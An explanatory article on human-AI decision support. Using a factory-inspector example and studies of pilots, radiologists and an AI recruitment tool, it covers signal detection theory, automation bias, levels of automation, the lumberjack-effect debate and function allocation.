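# Human-AI decision support: what the person is shown at decision time, and who is responsible for the outcome

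## What information can a person have when deciding with a machine's help?

A decision support system is a device or program that gives measurements, assessments or recommendations to a person deciding a case. Examples include intensive-care monitors, bank fraud alerts and cockpit warnings, and many newer systems use artificial intelligence to classify a scan or a transaction. The person usually makes the final decision but may know little about the case beyond what the system shows, which makes it hard to settle who is responsible when the decision turns out wrong.

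In about the simplest case, a factory inspector sees an item and a warning light. Items arrive one at a time, and the inspector presses Accept or Reject for each. Defective items tend to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlap, so the inspector can't be sure by looking. The light turns red when an automatic classifier rates the item as defective and green when it rates it as intact, but the classifier also makes mistakes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, built this task on a computer screen for students at Tel Aviv University. Rectangles stood for the items, and 40% of them were defective. Participants earned a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

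The information at decision time is everything the inspector knows about an item when pressing the button. It includes the inspector's own information, which is the item's length as the inspector sees it, and shared information from the system, which is the colour of the light.

### Four stages of a decision

The usual way to take such a decision apart comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Someone or something has to acquire information, analyse it, select an action and carry the action out. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the person and the machine separate values at each of the first three stages, and let the design of the system determine how the two selected actions combine into one implemented action. Suppose that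 the factory's classifier weighs each item while the inspector looks at its length:

| Stage | What the inspector may hold | What the system may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The length, as seen | The weight, as measured |
| Analysing it | An estimate of the chance of a defect | A calculated chance of a defect |
| Selecting an action | A preference for Accept or Reject | A classification, red or green |
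| Carrying it out | The press of the button | Control of the scrap gate, if the design includes it |

The light shows only the system's classification. The person doesn't see the weight or the calculated chance, so an item just over the classifier's threshold produces the same red light as an item far beyond it.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) hold that three design choices determine which of the system's values the person receives in addition to their own: the level of automation, the function allocation and the interface. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine performs, from none to all. In the factory, it determines whether the machine only weighs the item or also classifies it. Function allocation is the assignment of each task to the person, the machine or both, and it determines whether the inspector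 still measures the length. The interface consists of the displays, alerts and controls between the person and the machine, and it determines whether a screen shows the weight or only a colour.

This is a premise of their model rather than an experimental result, and it is incomplete because automation can also take away information the person used to have. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe paper mills where automation moved the operators from the plant floor into control rooms. The operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on, and the new displays did not necessarily replace that information.

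### Three versions of the inspector's station

A numerical example in the 2023 paper, adapted here to the factory, shows how much the design can matter for a single item. One item in five is defective. The light turns red for 69% of defective items and 7% of intact ones. It now turns red for an item that is much shorter than even the average intact item.

| Station | What the inspector has | Chance that the item is defective |
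|---|---|---|
| Light only | A red light; a cover hides the item | 72% |
| Item only | A very short item; no light | 1% |
| Both | A red light and a very short item | 8% |

An inspector who sees only the light should reject the item. At the other two stations, the inspector should accept it, because the item is so short that its length outweighs the evidence from a fairly good classifier. Accepting will still be a mistake in about 8 of every 100 such cases.

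The 8% comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a defect by the strength of each piece of evidence. Douer and Meyer assume that the inspector knows the light's error rates and that the two readings err independently. If the classifier also measured length, its red light would partly repeat what the inspector had already seen, and the calculation would count some evidence twice. Douer and Meyer also assume that the inspector is rational and calculates correctly, so the figures describe what the inspector could conclude, and a tired person may conclude something else.

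### Sensitivity and response criterion

How much weight the light should get depends on how well the light and the inspector each distinguish defective items from intact ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, measures this ability as sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula as separation divided by spread.

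If intact items average 10 cm and defective ones 11 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each group, the averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1. If defective items averaged 12.3 cm, d′ would be 2.3 and the task would be much easier.

The inspector also needs a cutoff, a length above which to press Reject. This cutoff is the response criterion, the strength of evidence at which a person or system gives a yes response. Each choice of cutoff produces a different mix of errors. The table shows 100 items, 40 of them defective, with d′ at 1 throughout.

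| Cutoff | Hits (defective, rejected) | Misses (defective, accepted) | False alarms (intact, rejected) | Intact, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 cm | 34 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 10.5 cm | 28 | 12 | 19 | 41 |
| 11.0 cm | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

Textbooks call the last column "correct rejections", which is confusing in a factory, since these are the items that the inspector rightly accepts.

Moving the cutoff reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other, without changing sensitivity. Heeger illustrates this with two equally trained radiologists who read the same scan. They have the same information, but one fears a missed tumour more and the other an unnecessary operation, so they answer differently. A hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity. Judi See, in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, found that 82 inspectors of parts for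 nuclear weapons correctly rejected 85% of the defective ones, but an inspector who rejected everything would score 100%. Overall accuracy can also mislead. In a worked example from the University of Birmingham, doctors and an automated recogniser are both right 80% of the time, yet the recogniser's sensitivity (d′) is 2.4 and the doctors' is 1.7. The recogniser's cutoff is too low, and the extra false alarms reduce its accuracy to the doctors' level.

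The best cutoff depends on how common defects are and on what each outcome is worth. With P for the proportion of defective items and V for the value of each outcome, the rule is:

β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V of a correct acceptance − V of a false alarm) / (V of a hit − V of a miss)]

Here β is how many times more likely the observed length must be among defective items than among intact ones before rejecting is the better choice. With the points in the 2019 experiment, β is (0.6 / 0.4) × (2 / 3) = 1. The inspector should therefore reject an item when its length is more likely among defective items than among intact ones, which for the lengths above means 10.5 cm or longer.

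A classifier's light changes P, the probability that an item is defective. Douer and Meyer used two classifiers, one with a d′ of 1 and one with a d′ of 2.3. The weaker one turned red for 69% of defective items and 31% of intact ones, so a red light was right 60% of the time and a green light 77%. The better one turned red for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, so a red light was right 82% of the time and a green light 91%. Replacing 40% with 60% or 82% in the rule shows how far a red light should move the cutoff for an inspector whose own d′ is 1. With the weaker classifier, the cutoff drops from 10.5 cm to about 9.7 cm, and nearly four in ten intact items are still short enough that the inspector should judge them intact despite a red light. With the better one, the cutoff drops to about 8.6 cm, and only about one in twelve intact items is short enough.

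### Automation bias

These cutoffs help separate sensible reliance from automation bias, which is following a system's output without giving due weight to other evidence. An inspector who follows the better light nearly every time may be weighing the evidence well. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of the bias as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

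Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output. For example, the light turns red and the inspector rejects an intact 8 cm item that lies in plain view. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the light stays green and a defective 13 cm item goes through because the inspector did not look up. The bias also occurs with systems more complex than alarms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

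A person can make either of these errors only if they had other evidence or could have got it. An inspector at the light-only station who rejects an intact item because the light is red has made a mistake, but has not neglected any evidence.

### In the loop and on the loop

In the examples so far, nothing happens to an item until the inspector presses a button, so the inspector is in the loop. The factory could instead let the machine scrap every red-lit item after three seconds unless the inspector presses Keep. The inspector would then be on the loop, meaning that the machine acts unless the person stops it. Lee and Seppelt report older terms for much the same contrast, management by consent and management by exception.

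Douer and Meyer apply the distinction to a weapon that detects and classifies targets automatically. In their model, the operator has the same information and authority under either arrangement, and only the need for an active response to carry out the chosen action differs. This helps show that a person can be fully in the loop without being informed, as the inspector with the covered item is. But their model does not include time. An inspector who is still reading the display when the three seconds run out has rejected the item without deciding to.

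### Four kinds of responsibility

If the light turns red, the inspector presses Reject, and an intact item goes to scrap, "the inspector is responsible" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person, here the duty to sort the items. Porter and colleagues propose several tests for whether such an assignment is appropriate. One is whether the person can carry it out with the capabilities and support available. An order to check each item before rejecting it fails that test when a cover hides the item.

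Causal responsibility concerns the person's contribution to the outcome, but researchers use the term in two ways. Porter and colleagues count anything as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The inspector's button press qualifies, and so does the classifier's cutoff if a higher one would have left the light green. Douer and Meyer instead measure the share that the person alone contributed, which their ResQu model expresses as a number between 0 and 1. An inspector who always does what the light indicates is a cause of the rejection under Porter and colleagues' definition, but has a ResQu share of 0. The ResQu measure is more informative about what the inspector added to the machine.

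A person can therefore have a large role in a decision but only a small causal share in its outcome. Douer and Meyer give three reasons: the person may lack the authority to act, the system may be too opaque to control, or the person may have full authority but rarely change the result because of how the system and its environment behave.

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which may mean paying compensation, obeying a court order or facing punishment. Suppose an outside supplier made the scrapped item and the factory refuses to pay for it. A court might order the factory to pay, even though the inspector pressed the button. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. Porter and colleagues'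 condition is too strong if it means that whoever pays must have caused the loss, but the two positions are compatible if it means only that somebody must have caused it, even if the law makes somebody else pay.

Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame or praise. Porter and colleagues exclude the classifier because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and they count control and knowledge among the normal conditions for holding a person responsible. The three stations differ in what the inspector can know. If the item is covered and the light is red, which is right 82% of the time, the inspector has good reason to reject the item and deserves little blame if that turns out to be wrong. An inspector who never looked at an 8 cm item in full view deserves more blame, even though the duty to sort, the button press and the cost to the factory may be the same in both cases.

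## What does each level of automation pass on to the person?

The light at the inspector's station only classifies items. A machine could also suggest what to do with each one, or take that action itself and report afterwards. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank arranged such possibilities on a ten-level scale, which Parasuraman and colleagues restated in 2000. The scale ranks systems by the machine's authority, but each level also determines what the person learns about the decision and when.

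### Ten levels, read as rules about information

Suppose that the factory has five ways of dealing with an item: accept it, polish it, regrind it, sell it cheaply or scrap it.

| Level | What the machine does | What the inspector learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers every option | All five options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | "Polish or regrind" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Regrind" |
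| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | "Regrind", with a request for approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | "Regrind", while the time lasts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A report after the regrinding |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | A report, if the inspector thinks to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A report, if the machine's rules call for one |
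| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

From level 2 to level 4, the machine shows the person fewer options. If the item should be polished but the machine offers only regrinding or scrapping, the inspector has to remember that polishing is possible and suspect that the machine was wrong to omit it.

The inspector gets the same message at levels 4, 5 and 6. The only change from level 4 to level 5 is that the machine carries it out instead of the inspector. Level 6 puts the inspector on the loop, with a deadline for comparing the message with the item.

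From level 7 upwards, the report comes too late to affect the action, but it can still help if the action is reversible. A report of a cheap sale may be useful before the item leaves the building, while a report of a scrapped item only helps with the next one. At level 8, the inspector needs some reason to ask for a report. At level 9, the inspector can't tell whether silence means that the machine did nothing unusual or that it did something its rules don't class as worth reporting.

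The scale does not specify whether the person sees the evidence behind a recommendation. A level 4 system might show the inspector the word "Regrind" next to the item's weight and the calculated chance of a defect, or it might show the word alone. Only the first design gives the inspector any grounds for disagreeing.

### A separate level for each stage

The 2000 model deals with part of this problem by giving a system a separate level of automation for each of the four stages of a decision. The ten-level scale mostly describes one stage, selecting an action.

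Two stations can both suggest "Regrind" and leave the work to the inspector. At the first, the machine weighs the item, displays the weight and calculates the chance of a defect. At the second, the inspector measures the item by hand and types in the length, and the machine looks up the recommended treatment. A single scale of automation puts both at level 4, but the inspectors have different information. The first knows the machine's assessment but may never have looked at the item, while the second knows the item first-hand but has no assessment from the machine.

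*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus's defence division, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, for each of the four stages. In the stage of acquiring information, the system collects and filters the data at levels 3, 4 and 5. The operator can change the filter's criteria at level 3, can see but not change them at level 4, and can do neither at level 5. An operator at level 5 therefore cannot know what kind of data the system has left out.

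Ruscio and colleagues apply their levels to an arrival manager, a program that uses flight plans, radar and weather data to work out the order in which aircraft should land.

| Stage | Level | What the air traffic controller has |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3 | Filtered data, with criteria the controller can inspect and change |
| Analysing it | 5 | The calculated sequence, but not the criteria behind it |
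| Selecting an action | 2 | A proposed adjustment, such as a two-minute delay, to approve or replace |
| Carrying it out | 0 | Full control, since the controller gives the pilots their instructions |

No single level describes this arrangement well, because the controller has complete authority over what the pilots hear but very little insight into why a flight should lose two minutes. For busier traffic, Ruscio and colleagues suggest raising the selection stage to level 3, where the controller has only a veto, and the last stage to level 4, where the system sends the aircraft its arrival time while the controller monitors. The controller would have the same information about the traffic but less time to use it.

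### Showing the assessment or the recommended action

Experiments have focused most on the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. A status display shows the person the system's assessment of the situation, while a command display, also called a recommendation, shows what to do about it.

In a 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury, students identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decided whether to engage them. One group saw the system's identification, another saw a recommended action, and a third saw both. When the system was right, all three kinds of aid improved performance by about the same amount. When it was wrong, the students who saw only the identification did better than those who received a recommendation.

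A plausible reason is that the person has to work backward from a recommended action to check it. Someone shown "hostile aircraft" can compare that label with the speed and course on the screen before deciding what to do, but someone shown "engage" must first infer how the system classified the aircraft.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested the same contrast on pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can require opposite responses, and the pilot may not be able to see either. The experiment used a "smart icing system", which detects ice by measuring its effect on the aircraft's performance and control (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. For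 each pilot, Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

Either display helped the pilots handle the ice when its information was accurate. When the information was inaccurate, they performed worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

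The experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. It also shows that a status display offers only limited protection, since a wrong assessment can mislead a pilot who has no independent way to find the ice. However, Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who combined this experiment with 17 others in a 2014 meta-analysis, ranked the pilots with accurate commands above those with accurate assessments.

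Which display is better on average therefore depends on how often the system is right. Let r be the proportion of cases in which it is right, G the extra performance that a command gives over an assessment in those cases, and L the extra loss when the system is wrong. The command display is better on average when:

r × G > (1 − r) × L

In a hypothetical case where a correct command adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 20, the system has to be right more than 20/22 of the time, or about 91%, for a net gain. Treating L as fixed, as the formula does, is optimistic because people tend to check a system less after a long run of correct outputs, so the loss from each error may grow as errors become rarer.

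### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person can disagree with a wrong recommendation, but when automation stops working altogether, they have to do the task by hand, perhaps after hours of watching. People often do this badly because they have lost track of what was happening or are out of practice, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

The term "out-of-the-loop problem" is confusing, because an inspector who approves every action is in the loop in the sense used so far, but can still have the problem if approving has become just pressing a button. Such an inspector has lost situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

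Onnasch and colleagues tested whether the problem gets worse as automation increases. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, counting a higher level or a later stage as more. They then ranked the same systems by participants' results and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation from −1 to +1 that compares how the two rankings order each pair of systems. With three systems, tau is 1 if all three pairs have the same order in both rankings, and (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, if one pair is reversed.

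| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. They found no level of automation below which the benefits came without risk, although some earlier researchers had recommended medium levels as a safe compromise.

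The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that went no further than analysing information with systems that selected an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing the action helps people maintain the awareness they need to take over. If that is right, the factory has less reason to worry about a machine that calculates the chance of a defect than about one that also picks the treatment.

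The −0.90 is less certain than it looks, because only two of those six experiments have a result for manual work after a breakdown. The situation awareness figure also needs some care, because awareness fell as automation increased in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Some of the measures were also indirect. Onnasch and colleagues counted commission and omission errors as signs of lost awareness, but a participant who followed a wrong recommendation may have understood the situation and trusted the machine more than their own judgement.

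The rankings also discard the size of each effect. Onnasch and colleagues scored two systems as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant, so a real but modest effect in a small experiment counts the same as no effect. They used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

### Does the trade-off appear in real control rooms?

Most participants in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and that the military participants in one of those four had no expertise in the task. In those four experiments, the correlations for performance while the automation worked were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, an average of about 0.05. The average was about 0.66 in the twelve student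 experiments with data on the same outcome.

Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. The operators worked through complex scenarios with four levels of automation for their procedures. The level of automation made no significant difference to routine performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased. The effect was large and in the opposite direction to what the meta-analysis would predict.

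This is a good reason not to apply the student results directly to a control room, but it is weaker evidence that the trade-off disappears among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning's table has no figure for their operators' work by hand after a breakdown. Of the four earlier experiments without students, only a study of air traffic controllers has such a figure, and it is zero. Professionals are also hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

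The two sides debated this in the journal *Human Factors*. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack predictions in a simulator, with expert operators doing realistic control tasks, and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation) that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what anyone could conclude from the study. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and remained sceptical that the predictions hold in complex work.

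Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list a series of simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The studies began in 1997 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. They say that after about twenty years of such work, models from human factors research had shown little ability to predict how operators would perform.

### Are levels any use to designers?

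David Kaber, a human factors researcher who ran several of the experiments in the meta-analysis, has defended levels of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he concedes to critics that individual experiments give inconsistent results and that much of the research relies on artificial tasks. He still thinks levels are useful to designers, who he says have nothing better, and wants researchers to develop more detailed versions. He also cites the engineering body SAE, which adopted six levels for automated driving. Researchers have since also proposed levels for AI agents.

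Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that a more detailed model would help, because it would need more data on how people perform under each arrangement. They quote a 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would. They also reject the argument that designers should keep using levels of automation until a replacement arrives. If a model predicts badly, using it in a safety-critical design could be worse than admitting that no general prediction is available.

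Their best evidence comes from people who tried to use levels at work. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines at first set a strict hierarchy of cockpit automation but dropped it after some experience. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and the resulting combinations can't be ranked in a single order. The airlines then let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the chief software architect of a group at Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

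The airlines' experience is mainly evidence against using a single scale for automation. A description with a separate level for each function could represent a cockpit where the autopilot is on and the throttle is off. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this option but argue that a framework with enough separate scales would describe each cockpit in detail and no longer give general predictions about how pilots will perform. The drilling engineers objected more broadly that the whole concept was too abstract for their purpose.

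Ruscio and colleagues acknowledged many of these criticisms but still built a new framework. Engineers have to decide what the person and the machine will each do before they can design an interface, and shared terms help different specialists discuss that division. The new framework had yet to be validated when it was published, and one aim of the validation work was to predict performance better.

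Researchers still disagree about the lumberjack effect. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson asked what should count as an automation failure in an experiment, and fifteen commentaries followed, some of which continued the dispute over the effect. NASA lecture slides present the effect as established and add that transparency, meaning displays that let the operator see what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm. The evidence supports the effect reasonably well for simple tasks and newly trained people, but it is too thin to settle the matter for experts in complex work. The most useful addition would be an experiment in which licensed operators lose, without warning, automation that had been choosing their actions, with enough operators to detect a moderate drop in performance.

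Some designers have tried to avoid choosing a single level by using adaptive automation, in which the system changes its degree of automation during operation, for example by taking on more when the operator is overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found that this generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller number of studies suggested that it also helped operators notice failures and recover from them. But O'Hara and Higgins found little guidance for designers. With adaptive automation, the operator also has to know how much of the task the machine is doing at decision time.

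## How does the division of tasks affect what the person can check?

An inspector can catch a wrong red light only by comparing it with other evidence, such as the item's length or a customer's complaint. The availability of that evidence depends on function allocation, the division of tasks between person and machine, because people who stop doing a task usually also stop collecting the evidence it gave them. The usual methods of allocating tasks are based on ability, feasibility or cost, and they change the person's evidence as a side effect.

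### Four ways to divide the work

Comparison allocation gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces the best-known guide, a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. It listed people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines as better at speed, force, repetitive work, short-term storage, calculation and doing many things at once. By this list, the factory's inspector would look for odd shapes while the machine weighed the items and did the arithmetic. The inspector would then have first-hand evidence about every item's appearance, but would lose it if machines became better at looking, because the task would pass to the machine.

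Leftover allocation automates everything that technology can handle and leaves the rest to people. Gaps in the technology then determine what the person finds out. If the factory's camera can't capture the inside of a hollow part, the inspector might feel inside for burrs with a finger but know nothing first-hand about the outside.

Economic allocation means automating a task only when a machine is cheaper than a worker. The inspector measures items while cameras cost more, but no longer has first-hand measurements once cameras become cheaper, even if the cameras are no more accurate than before.

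Adaptive automation uses adaptive allocation, in which tasks move between the person and the machine during operation. In Inagaki's airliner example, the pilots may steer during the climb while the automation manages altitude. They often hand over both tasks in cruise and may take one back on the descent. The person therefore has evidence about only some of the work. An inspector who resumes measuring after an hour of watching knows the lengths of the items measured since then, but not of those the machine handled.

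Critics quoted by Inagaki call Fitts's list too general and say that using it properly would require data on each specific context, which mostly don't exist. Thomas Sheridan wanted to stop treating people and machines as competitors but keep the idea that their abilities are complementary. Inagaki adds that leftover and economic allocation ignore human characteristics, so operators may not know which tasks are theirs. Complementary abilities aren't enough to ensure that a person can check the machine, because both can still depend on the same faulty measurement.

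### New evidence and second looks

Suppose the machine does all the measuring and its scale reads 5 grams too heavy. The inspector sees the weight, the calculated chance of a defect and a red light. All three agree because they come from the same wrong reading. The inspector can still notice a red light next to a low chance of a defect, or a weight that no item could have. But the inspector can't tell a plausible wrong weight from a correct one, and more displays won't help if they all depend on the same scale.

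*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the overlap between what the person and the machine can each find out as something for designers to consider, along with how hard it is to get new information. Signal detection theory shows how much the overlap matters. If two readers err independently, their combined sensitivity is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). If they are equally sensitive but their errors have a correlation of ρ, their combined sensitivity is d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). The table applies these formulas to a machine with a d′ of 1, assuming that half the items are defective and both kinds of error are weighted equally.

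| What the inspector adds | Combined d′ | Correct decisions per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 69 |
| A second look at the same data (d′ of 1, errors correlated at 0.8) | 1.05 | 70 |
| Weak new evidence (d′ of 0.5, independent errors) | 1.12 | 71 |
| Good new evidence (d′ of 1, independent errors) | 1.41 | 76 |

An inspector with weak evidence of their own adds more here than an equally skilled inspector who rechecks the machine's data. A second look still helps when mistakes come from lapses of attention, because two tired people rarely miss the same things and the correlation is well below 0.8. The table also assumes that the inspector combines the evidence perfectly, which radiologists did not do when researchers tested them.

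### Radiologists with an AI prediction, a patient history or both

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment separately varied whether they also saw an AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so it offered a second reading of the same image without the evidence in the history.

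To judge accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists each to estimate the probability of a finding, and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI alone agreed with the specialists on these findings better than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction with a typical radiologist's judgement would have scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

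| What the experiment added to the X-ray | Effect on the radiologists' probabilities |
|---|---|
| AI prediction | 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no significant improvement against the specialists' standard |
| Patient history | No significant move towards the AI's, but 4% closer to the specialists' standard |

Only the history helped, not the AI, which fits the argument for independent evidence. But the benefit was small. The average gap from the standard was about 22 percentage points, so a 4% reduction is less than one point. The specialists who set the standard had also read the histories, so readers who saw them may have had an advantage in matching it.

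On average, the gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out. The predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened it when the probability the AI gave was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI, and worsened the performance of those who were already highly confident that a finding was absent.

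Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own information)

This d is a weight, unrelated to d′. A reader who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading had not already covered. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own information. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray.

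A hypothetical patient shows how the two mistakes interact. The radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's output is six times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the correct estimate would be 60%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist's estimate rises only to 32%. If the AI had reacted only to the shadow the radiologist had already considered, the correct estimate would still be 20%, and 32% would be too high.

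The radiologists could even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance of a finding that only 10% of patients have. On its own, that is evidence for the finding, but for a radiologist who has looked at the X-ray and thinks the chance is 60%, it is probably evidence against, because the AI would usually give a higher number if the finding were there. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct updating would have lowered them.

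Ignorance of the AI's ability does not easily explain the underweighting. The radiologists had read about its performance and seen 50 example cases, and in a closing survey only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They may still have misunderstood how its errors related to their own. Agarwal and colleagues, who did not preregister this part of the analysis, do not determine whether this or faulty reasoning was the cause. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment on AI recommendations, compares its results with these data and also describes the radiologists' behaviour as automation neglect.

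Results also varied among radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined which radiologists gained accuracy across 15 findings, counting a radiologist's probability estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, perhaps because they knew when to defer to the AI. This second pattern is less certain because it was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one limited to the largest group of radiologists.

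An experiment may also miss how reliance changes as people get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or started checking it less carefully, and rates of agreement can't distinguish the two. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of whether individual readings were correct.

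### Which job applicants does anyone see?

The radiologists could see the X-ray whatever the AI predicted, but in recruitment a system can determine whether anyone looks at a case at all. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering but had not yet introduced. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the supplier for more than ten hours in total, and studied documents from the municipality and the supplier.

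The information-flow method represents a decision process as a network. Each node holds information, such as a CV or a score, and each link is a step that turns one piece of information into another, labelled with the person or system that performs it. To find out who took part in a rejection, an analyst follows the links back from it. If every step on the way is labelled with a system, no person took part.

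In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each score every CV on a four-grade scale and then meet to choose a shortlist. The shortlisted candidates take a personality test and have an interview, and the hiring manager makes the final choice after reference checks. The AI tool removes applicants who fail fixed requirements, interviews the others by chat, scores their answers and ranks them, all without using their CVs.

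Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of using the tool in this process. To illustrate them, suppose that 200 people apply, 50 fail the fixed requirements, and the cutoff in the maximal use passes the top 15.

| Use of the tool | What the municipality's staff would have | Applicants rejected without staff seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 150 CVs to read and score themselves | 50 |
| Alternative | The AI's ranking and scores for 150 people, to discuss at the meeting | 50 |
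| Maximal | 15 people to test and interview | 185 |

In the maximal use, the tool would reject 135 people on rank alone. Brännström and colleagues describe this group as "unseen by any human assessor". According to their diagram of the tool, however, the supplier sends a minority of candidates' answers to outside evaluators for scoring. A low-ranked applicant might have had one human reader, but that reader would not have worked for the municipality or taken part in its decision.

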